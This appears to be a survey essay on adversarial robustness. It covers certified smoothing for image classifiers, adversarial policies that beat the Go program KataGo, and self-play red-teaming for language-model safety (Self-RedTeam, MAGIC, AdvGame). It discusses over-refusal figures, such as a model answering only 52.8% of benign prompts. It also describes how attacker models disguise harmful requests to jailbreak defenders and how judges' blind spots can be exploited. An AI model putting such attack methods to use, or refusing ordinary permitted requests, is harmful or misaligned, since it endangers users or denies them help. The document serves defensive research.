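The theorem fails with three or more classes. Suppose three equally common images have different labels, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture but cannot do this for all three at once. A deterministic classifier must choose one label for each shared picture, so it can protect at most one image, and its error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability has an error rate of 1/2. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling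 the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct data distributions where randomisation significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identify three conditions the data must meet for randomisation to help.

Both results concern the average failure rate for a single attempt. If the attacker in the three-image example can submit the same picture twice, the coin-tossing classifier fails at least once with probability 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the deterministic classifier. The case for randomising each answer is therefore weak in a system that allows retries.

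### A worst case that can be certified

Noise has a more dependable use inside a deterministic rule. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ covers the image. If the most common label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation of length less than

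$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Length here is the ordinary Euclidean kind, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The proof uses the worst classifier $f$ consistent with the observed probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Shifting the image by a distance $r$ lowers the top label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half when $r < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the classifier to assign the top label to about 97.7% of noisy copies. The proof doesn't require information about the network's internals or a search for attacks.

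Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it took 110 seconds per image. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that $g$ labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

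| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Larger radii require more noise, which destroys detail the classifier needs. These are 2019 results, but *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described randomised smoothing as the state of the art for certifying robustness to perturbations measured this way.

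A certificate gives a lower bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound. If an attack leaves 60% accuracy, the worst-case accuracy is at most 60%, while a certified accuracy of 49% means that it is at least 49%, up to sampling error. The certificate does not show that the classifier is the minimax one, since another might have a better worst case, but an evaluator deciding whether to trust a particular model does not need to know this.

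The ideal classifier $g$ differs from the system a developer would run, which has to estimate the vote from a limited number of noisy copies. This system abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can force it to abstain often with perturbations just inside the certified radius. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to remove the remaining randomness from randomised classifiers by drawing the random numbers once, in advance, and taking a majority vote over them for every input. With enough draws, the worst-case loss of the resulting deterministic classifier stays closely related to that of the original, and an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same image.

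The certified threat set is also very small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about a third of a brightness level out of 255. The CIFAR-10 attacker could change every value by 8 levels, which on a picture of that size would be a perturbation of length 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

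## Go programs trained by self-play

The guarantees for image classifiers cover only tiny perturbations, because nobody can list everything an attacker might do to a picture. In Go, an attacker can only place a legal stone or pass. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game is zero-sum and a scoring rule determines the winner, so training needs neither a proxy for winning nor a fallible judge. Go also has perfect information, meaning both players see the whole board, so an optimal player doesn't need to randomise and a single network could in principle play the minimax strategy. If self-play, which trains a program on games against itself, can reach that strategy in any complex game, it should be able to do so in Go.

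### How self-play is supposed to get there

KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learns only from self-play, as its creator Wu explained in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows promising moves to an unexamined position and uses the network's estimate there to revise the ratings of the moves that led to it. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match its move probabilities to the search's choices and its win estimates to the results of the games. The improved network improves the search, and the process repeats.

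Suppose this went on until no strategy did better against the program than the program itself does. Let $L(x,y)$ be the probability that program $x$ loses to opponent $y$, with colours assigned at random and draws impossible. A program loses to its own copy half of the time, so for every opponent $y$,

$$L(x,y) \le L(x,x) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Nobody could beat such a program more than half of the time. It would be a minimax strategy, and two copies of it would form a Nash equilibrium.

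This hope has some theoretical support. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In the oldest version, fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. KataGo instead improves in small steps against an opponent that plays much as it does, so self-play tests the inequality mainly on opponents that resemble $x$, although it has to hold for every $y$.

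### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for a $y$ that self-play had missed. They froze a KataGo network and trained an adversary on games against it, using only the adversary's moves as training data so that the adversary would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The adversary also used a tree search, but whenever the search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the move. This required being able to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights.

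The adversary started from random weights and would have learned little from losing every game to a strong opponent. It therefore played early, weak versions of KataGo first. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and later to opponents that used more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

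They repeated the attack on the patched version and got something more interesting. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The patch wasn't the cause, because the same adversary also beat the original program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
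| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary used 600 visits and about 14% as much training compute as KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it.

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of cycle, and researchers knew that self-play can fail in such games. They had some reason to think Go was different, because earlier researchers had argued that these cycles become rarer as players get stronger. The cycle also shows that Wang and colleagues had not simply trained a better Go program.

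People can use the trick as well. One of the paper's authors, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Exploitability, and what a trained opponent reveals about it

With colours assigned at random, the value of Go is one half, so a program's exploitability is $E(x) = \max_y L(x,y) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Computing it exactly would mean searching a game with about $10^{170}$ positions. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an opponent instead. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, which standard reinforcement learning can tackle. The win rate of the trained opponent $\hat{y}$ then gives a lower bound:

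$$L(x,\hat{y}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le E(x).$$

If the adversary played black and white equally often, its 97.3% win rate means that the Go program's exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

How close the bound comes to the truth depends on the training. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, Timbers and colleagues could compute the exact answer, and their neural-network opponents recovered 86% to 97% of it. The method failed in chess, where the trained opponent found no way to beat a program that had been through 100,000 or more training steps, although this program was too weak to beat the standard engine Stockfish above level 5. A failed attack of this kind is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

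Results against ordinary opponents are an even worse guide, because exploitability depends on the opponent that would do the most damage, and a tournament samples only a few opponents. Even excellent opponents can fail to expose a weakness. A player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy of rock-paper-scissors, which picks at random, but loses every round to a player who always chooses paper. In Leduc poker, a nearly unexploitable program won only about 30% as much from a poorly trained program as a best response would have.

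KataGo had an outstanding record of this ordinary kind. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. It remains very strong in normal play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but he had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

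Exact exploitability can fail to distinguish strong Go programs from weak ones. With perfect play, one colour always wins. A deterministic program that makes even one losing mistake with that colour therefore loses every game to a best response, so its exploitability is 0.5, the same as that of a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of learning the exploit is a more informative measure. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it at a chosen rate without using more search per move than the program does. Each successful attack gives only an upper bound on this number, because another attack may need less compute.

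Only a proof could put an upper limit on how exploitable a Go program is, as certificates do for image classifiers, but proofs in Go cover only small parts of the game. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved puzzles about whether a group of stones can survive. An evaluator can check a program's answers to those puzzles against the solutions, but can't check its play over a whole game this way.

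### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making KataGo robust, and trained new adversaries against each.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a May 2023 network and got its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network and found a ring attack that still worked. They also found a new exploit, the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The developer added both attacks to the training data. By May 2024 the ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's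 from 91% to zero, but another adversary, using a bigger ring, beat the May 2024 network too.

The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. Then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If KataGo misjudged large rings because its network worked from patches, a transformer might do better.

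| Defence | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as share of program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
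| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each adversary's compute figure includes the training of the earlier adversaries it started from, which explains the 467%. The transformer had much less training than KataGo, and training the original adversary alone took four times as much compute as training the transformer. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer did.

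Each new KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries because its training data still contained games from every round, so the arms race did not cycle as alternating best responses do in game one. But new variants of the attack kept appearing. They look almost the same to a human, and an amateur can stop any of the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring falls. The network learned to handle each variant without learning that general rule.

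The arms race also made the network weaker in head-to-head play. With 4,096 visits on each side, the undefended network it started from won 66% of its games against the final one.

Another change of architecture has produced better results, but only against an old attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the attack's success probability from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 existing games by Wang and colleagues' adversary. KataGo's own defences also did well against old attacks, so the important test is against an adversary trained to beat the new network.

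### Would more search or more training close the gap?

More search helps the defending program, but how much depends on the attack. The win rate of the separately trained ring attack in the table fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Other attacks survive much better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the adversary still won 72% of games after the program's search was raised from 4,096 to ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Tseng and colleagues found that defended programs needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves with a fixed search budget. Search relies on the network's evaluations, which are badly wrong in the ring positions.

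The case for more adversarial training is stronger. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. Tseng and colleagues' compute estimates allow a rough check. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre chip) and won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 in total and won 75%. The later attack therefore used about two thirds more compute and won less often. But the compute used to train KataGo had nearly doubled over the same period, and an attacker who already had an earlier adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's training compute.

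In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways of finding attacks with less compute, so that the defender can train on many more of them. They also suggest methods that are closer to the theory than plain self-play. One is to train against a whole population of different strategies. Another is to approximate a Nash equilibrium with the algorithm behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) offers slight evidence for that algorithm. It used the algorithm to train a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and the program became harder for specially trained opponents to exploit as its training went on. It is not known whether either method would remove the ring weakness from a top Go program.

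Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is not experimental evidence, but it fits the earlier results. The minimax strategy was the right target for Go, and years of self-play produced a program that beats nearly everyone without reaching it. Reaching it through self-play between language models is harder, because the set of moves is vastly larger and the judge is imperfect.

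## Self-RedTeam: a language model attacking itself in a zero-sum game

KataGo was trained by self-play, and its exploitability was unknown until researchers trained an adversary against it. In an early attempt to bring language models to a Nash equilibrium, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead tracked exploitability during training. Their paper, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, describes the Red Teaming Game. An attacker model and a defender model talk for three rounds, and a toxicity model trained on human safety judgments scores each of the defender's responses. The attacker's reward is the toxicity score plus a bonus for varied attacks. The defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, so the game is zero-sum.

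Ma and colleagues keep a population of models on each side, starting with one attacker and one defender. They play every attacker against every defender and enter the results in a payoff table like the one in game one, with a language model for each row and column. They compute the equilibrium mix for this table, use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the defenders' mix and a new defender against the attackers' mix, add both to the table and repeat. Old opponents stay in the table, so a defender that forgets how to stop an earlier attack gets a lower payoff against the attacker that used it. They prove that the procedure converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium provided, among other things, that each new model is a best response apart from the diversity bonus and that the bonus fades to zero.

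The duality gap, which the paper calls exploitability, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 iterations. The true final gap may be higher, because the best responses are only approximate. For comparison, average toxicity in the paper's matches between models ranged from about −10 (safe) to 10 (harmful).

The varied opponents helped. A defender trained against one fixed attacker kept average toxicity at −9.65 against that attacker, but toxicity rose to 7.43 against an attacker from the population. By the end of training, the success rate of the human-written opening prompts had dropped from 52% to 1%, but about 10% of attacks in the later rounds still succeeded. A Nash equilibrium can allow such failures, because the value of a game can be a failure rate that no developer would accept, like the 0.34 in game one.

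### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, which replaces the populations with a single model that plays both sides. They argued that at an equilibrium of this game, the model gives no harmful responses.

Each game starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign requests. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half are benign but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public files. The model is first given the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed, either disguising a harmful request or making a benign one look suspicious. The same model is then given the defender's instructions and answers the rewritten prompt. It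 reasons privately in each role, and the opponent sees only the final text. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender without being rewritten.

The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's total.

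| Prompt | Response | Defender's game reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refusal | $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Harmful | Harmful | $-r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Benign | Harmless answer | $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
| Benign | Refusal | $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ |
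| Benign | Harmful answer | $-r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ |

Two more rewards fall outside this zero-sum part. Both roles earn one for following the required format, and the attacker earns the other if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed. This second reward keeps a balance of harmful and benign prompts in the game, but it also discourages the attacker from disguising a harmful request so well that the judge classifies it as benign, even though real attackers would want such a disguise.

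At each training step, the model plays a batch of games against itself with its weights frozen. The judge scores the games, and reinforcement learning then shifts the shared weights towards outputs that received more reward than usual for their role. Liu and colleagues found it critical to compare attacks only with attacks and defences only with defences. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the main version, the model also trains on 30,000 examples of its own ordinary answers, which preserve its conversational ability. A run lasts 200 steps and takes two to four hours on four data-centre GPUs.

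Sharing weights between the attacker and defender saves memory but fits the theory poorly. Nash equilibrium concerns changes by one player alone, whereas an update to this attacker can also change the defender. The roles did interfere in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused about 25% of requests to rewrite a prompt when playing the attacker. The Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. *ACEA* (2026) contrasts Self-RedTeam with *MAGIC*, which separates the roles to avoid conflicting updates. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also sets two language models against each other.

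### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns an idealised version of the game, with a judge's reward $r$ between −1 and 1. A harmful response earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns zero or more. With $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ for the defender's average reward when the attacker plays $\pi_A$ and the defender plays $\pi_D$, the attacker tries to lower $V$ and the defender tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

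Theorem 1 states that if $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt has a reward of at least zero, and is therefore safe. The theorem assumes that the defender can always refuse and that a refusal never earns a negative reward, because it is unhelpful but harmless.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt $y_0$ draws a harmful response from the equilibrium defender. An attacker who sent $y_0$ every time would hold that defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as this, so the equilibrium value is no higher than −1. Now swap the defender for one that refuses everything, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which earns at least zero against any attacker. Then

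$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_{y_0},\pi_D^*) = -1 \;<\; 0 \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{y_0}$ is the attacker who always sends $y_0$. The defender would gain by switching to refusals, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium, so there is no such prompt.

The argument is correct for the idealised game with one fixed response per prompt. It also helps explain the results of the Red Teaming Game, where non-toxic responses earn the defender a positive reward too. If a defender there could have learned to refuse everything, and refusals counted as non-toxic, a true equilibrium would have left no successful attacks. The 10% that remained suggests that the models were some way from equilibrium, despite their low measured exploitability.

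### What the theorem leaves open

"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge. If the judge mistakes a harmful response for a harmless one, an equilibrium can contain that response. Self-play won't reveal the mistake, because the attacker gets no reward for a harmful response that the judge misses.

The theorem also describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues state in an appendix. Jaques, one of the paper's authors, also made the guarantee conditional on reaching equilibrium in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), but expected the changing defender to force the attacker to find more varied attacks until it covered the whole space of attacks. KataGo is a discouraging precedent, since years of self-play with a perfect judge left it vulnerable to an attack that amateurs can stop.

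Liu and colleagues measured more variety with self-play, but nothing close to full coverage. They sorted about 250 attacks from late in training into a published list of 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic 86% of the time. The self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time, and its attacks were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 4.6 tactics. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play on a larger scale and reports that training against many defenders kept the attacker from settling on a single strong attack. This result supports going back to populations.

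The proof also treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its responses, so the argument bounds only the average reward at each prompt. Suppose the lowest reward the equilibrium attacker can force is zero, using blatantly harmful prompts that the defender refuses. Suppose also that another prompt draws an excellent safe answer, worth 1, half the time and a harmful one, worth −1, the other half. The average is zero, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt and the equilibrium still holds. But a user who sent it ten times would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one harmful response. *MAGIC* criticises the theorem for guaranteeing safety only in expectation, and uses subgame-perfect equilibrium to rule out such responses.

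### A fallback that the rules forbid

The rewards for format and faithful rewriting make the training game not exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as soft penalties for leaving a set of permitted strategies. When each player is restricted to its permitted set, the payoff is zero-sum again, and they conclude in the appendix that Theorem 1 applies unchanged.

The proof fails if defenders must not refuse benign queries, because it reaches its contradiction by having the defender switch to refusing everything, which that rule forbids. If every permitted defender sometimes mistook a disguised harmful prompt for a benign one and answered it, the equilibrium defender would too.

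The conflict between safety and answering benign prompts also occurs in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by self-play without private reasoning, the model moved a long way towards the defender that refuses everything. Only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts succeeded against it, but it answered only 52.8% of benign prompts phrased to look harmful.

Dropping the ban is one way to repair the proof, since the payoffs already penalise refusing benign prompts. Refusing everything is then allowed and earns at worst $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$, which is at least zero if $r_{\text{harm}} \geq r_{\text{refusal}}$. The inequality must be strict for every harmful response to earn a negative reward, because a harmful answer to a benign prompt earns $r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{harm}}$.

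Keeping the ban requires a different fallback. Suppose the permitted strategies include one that refuses every prompt the judge counts as harmful and answers all others harmlessly. It earns $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ on every prompt, the maximum in the table of rewards. The equilibrium defender must average the maximum too, or it would gain by switching to this strategy. It must also earn the maximum on each prompt, or the attacker would switch to a prompt where the defender earns less. (An attacker that has to write benign prompts for benign seeds can still make this switch whenever its seed matches the prompt's type.) An average equal to the maximum rules out even occasional harmful responses, so this repair also closes the gap left by randomness.

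The repaired theorem is stronger than the original, but it assumes far more. A network can easily learn to refuse everything, but the repaired theorem requires one that agrees with the judge about every prompt, however well disguised, which is most of what the developer hoped to get from training. If the best available network makes mistakes, the attacker will concentrate on the prompts that cause them, and the theorem does not quantify how often the defender then fails.

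### What five models gained

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. The attack success rates below are for WildJailbreak's ready-made adversarial prompts and for two outside attackers that adapt to the model, PAIR and the multi-turn X-Teaming. The last column shows how often the model answered benign prompts phrased to look harmful.

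| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | X-Teaming | Benign prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | – | – | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | – | – | 99.2% → 80.6% |

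These are real improvements with only a modest increase in refusals, except in the model with its safety training removed, which refused many more benign prompts. But they are smaller than the headline figure suggests. Jaques's talk describes the procedure as 95% safer than standard training, while the paper gives 95% as the upper end of the range. Llama, for example, reached that figure on one set of undisguised harmful prompts, where its failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The average relative improvement across the tests of harmful prompts was between 33% and 45% for the four ordinary models.

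During training, the defender's rate of harmless responses to its own attacker levelled off near 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had reached the safe region predicted by the theorem. However, a defender also scores near 100% if its attacker is weak, and the results on outside attacks support that explanation. The 14B model still failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, as scored by WildGuard, the judge used in training. In the idealised game, a single such failure shows that the players are not in equilibrium.

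X-Teaming is the harder test, and progress against it was uneven. Against the 14B model, it succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful behaviours (66%), down from 38 (76%), a difference that could easily be chance. The 3B model improved much more, from 44 to 31. In *MAGIC*'s re-test of the 7B model, X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 94.9% to 89.9%.

To find out whether the moving attacker made the difference, Liu and colleagues also trained models in the defender's role alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B, where "own answers" means the extra training on ordinary conversation and the last column is a win rate against GPT-4o at following instructions:

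| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Instruction-following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, own answers | 50.5% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, own answers | 37.2% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

Self-play beats defender-only training in both pairs. The extra conversation training restores the model's ability to follow instructions but loses some of the safety gain, with attack success on WildJailbreak rising from 27.2% to 37.2%. For the 7B model and Llama, self-play with own answers has a narrower advantage. It still does better on WildJailbreak, the source of the training seeds, but defender-only training does very slightly better on HarmBench's adversarial prompts (15.9% against 16.1% for the 7B model, and 13.7% against 14.4% for Llama).

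The comparison also changes more than one thing. The defender-only models seem to have trained on the seeds as written, while the self-play models saw many of them in rewritten, adversarial form and had 50% more training samples. Some of the gain may therefore come just from training on disguised prompts. Training a defender on rewrites from a fixed attacker would separate that effect from the effect of an adapting attacker.

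### Did the model only learn to please the judge?

A model trained on a classifier's verdicts may learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming safer. Among other evidence against this, Liu and colleagues retrained the 7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. The retrained model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 safety measures, and the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's quirks, the retrained model should have scored worse.

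The outside attacks also used other judges. X-Teaming used GPT-4o, while PAIR and a third attacker, AutoDAN, used a separate classifier. Attack success rates still fell for every model tested. Liu and colleagues also report gains on all four benchmarks that have fixed labels for which prompts are harmful. This is nearly right, but Llama's score on one of them, StrongREJECT, fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. The labels are only a partial check because they determine whether a prompt is harmful, but not whether the response is a refusal.

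Together, these results make it unlikely that the average gains are an artefact of one classifier. They are much weaker support for the theorem's claim about every prompt, because a single blind spot shared by the judges would defeat it. Different judges can easily all miss harmful content in code or in a rare language, for instance. In the safety benchmarks, the classifiers also received only the first 512 tokens of each answer, roughly a page of text, so anything harmful after that point did not count.

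## MAGIC and AdvGame: changing the order of moves and the payoffs

Self-RedTeam's theorem allows a defender to respond harmfully to a prompt occasionally, as long as its average reward on that prompt is at least zero. Two later methods try to do better by changing the game. *MAGIC* aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to every prompt. AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, gives the attacker and the defender goals that are not exact opposites. Both methods also train two separate models instead of one. AdvGame's designers argue that a model that writes harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender.

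### A best response to every prompt

Suppose an attacker can send only two prompts and the game is zero-sum. The entries are the defender's rewards.

| | Harmful response | Best safe response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | −1 | 0 (refusal) |
| Prompt 2 | −1 | 1 (good answer) |

Suppose the defender always refuses prompt 1 and, on prompt 2, tosses a fair coin between the good answer and the harmful response. Both prompts then have an average payoff of zero, so an attacker who always sends prompt 1 has no reason to switch. The defender has no reason to improve on prompt 2 because it never arrives, which is the same gap as in Self-RedTeam's theorem. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame-perfect, because once prompt 2 arrives, the good answer earns 1 and the coin toss averages 0.

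The theorem in *MAGIC* generalises this. It assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that the judge scores at zero or above. Then in any subgame-perfect equilibrium,

$$r_D(y_A,y_D)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every prompt } y_A \text{ and every response } y_D \text{ with } \pi_D^*(y_D\mid y_A)>0.$$

A defender's average score can equal the highest possible score only if the defender puts all of its probability on responses with that score. A defender that plays a best response to a prompt therefore uses only top-scoring responses. The top score is at least as high as the fallback's, and harmful responses score below zero, so the defender never gives one, however often an attacker retries.

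The proof doesn't use the attacker or require the game to be zero-sum. The theorem amounts to the claim that a model which maximises the judge's score on every prompt never gives a response that the judge scores below a refusal. This is true, but most of the difficulty is in training a model that does maximise the score on every prompt.

### What MAGIC trains

Training covers only a sample of prompts. MAGIC first fine-tunes an attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with written reasoning for each rewrite. The attacker and defender then take turns training for 15 steps while the other stays fixed. The seed prompts again come from WildJailbreak, and half of them are harmful. The defender gives four responses to each rewritten prompt, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the average of the four. Training uses batches of 64 prompts and stops at step 200, so the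 defender practises on at most 12,800 attacks. The code release for *MAGIC* lists "learns pointwise-safe responses" among its contributions, but the theorem assumes optimal responses to every prompt and doesn't show that training produces them.

The theorem also follows the order of moves within a conversation, where the defender responds after seeing the prompt. The developer, however, commits to one set of weights before any attacker arrives. If a network could represent any mapping from prompts to responses, this difference wouldn't matter, because the developer could fix the best response to each prompt in advance. Real networks share weights across prompts, so a change that blocks a disguised request may make the model refuse a harmless question. There may be no available model that responds optimally to every prompt. The developer then faces a leader's problem that subgame perfection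 doesn't solve, which is choosing where the model will fail, knowing that attackers will look for those places.

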